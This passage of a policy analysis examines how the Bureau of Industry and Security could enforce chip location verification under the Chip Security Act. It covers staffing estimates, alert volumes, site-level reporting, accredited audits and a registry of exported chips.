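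The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would require ten full-time employees. At an average of $240,000 a year each, they would cost $12 million between 2026 and 2031, or roughly 1% of BIS's present budget each year. The estimate covers writing the rules, processing licence applications, identifying unlicensed exporters and preparing reports, but does not mention investigating failed location checks. The office also expected very few additional people or companies to be penalised, which suggests that it did not foresee many new cases.

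Whether that is realistic depends on how BIS defines a failure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law considers location verification unreliable and ineffective at scale, and a badly written rule could prove it right. Ten employees work about 18,000 hours a year. If they spent half that time on alerts and each alert took four hours, they could handle about 2,250 a year, or 43 a week. A million chips would produce 10,000 alerts a week at a 1% failure rate.

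The bill allows BIS to avoid this by giving companies time to check and repair a mechanism before they report. BIS could also ask for one report per site. Suppose the million chips were in 500 data centres and, in a typical month, 2% of the sites had a failure that the operator could not explain. BIS would receive ten reports a month, few enough for a small team to read properly and pass the worst to BIS's agents.

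The drawback of this filtering is that the company that sold the chips or operates them would decide which failures had innocent explanations. BIS would need to recheck a sample of the dismissed failures. It could at least punish a false explanation, since any breach of the new rules would violate export control law under the bill. Proving that a company lied about an audit or a failed check should be easier than proving what happened to its chips in China.

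Audits would create a different burden. Grunewald's estimate of 70 inspections a month for every million chips comes to 840 a year, more than half the number of end-use checks BIS now makes for all goods. The June text does not require BIS to carry out the audits itself, so BIS could leave them to accredited firms, but it would then have to approve those firms and watch for any that go easy on the companies they audit.

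The bureau would also need a list of exported chips to compare the reports against, because a company could truthfully report that all its enrolled chips are in Malaysia while chips it never enrolled are in Shenzhen. The bill allows Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, but does not require it. Rehman would make the record compulsory. This may be the most useful change for enforcement that Commerce can still make, and it could do so in the final rule without going back to Congress.
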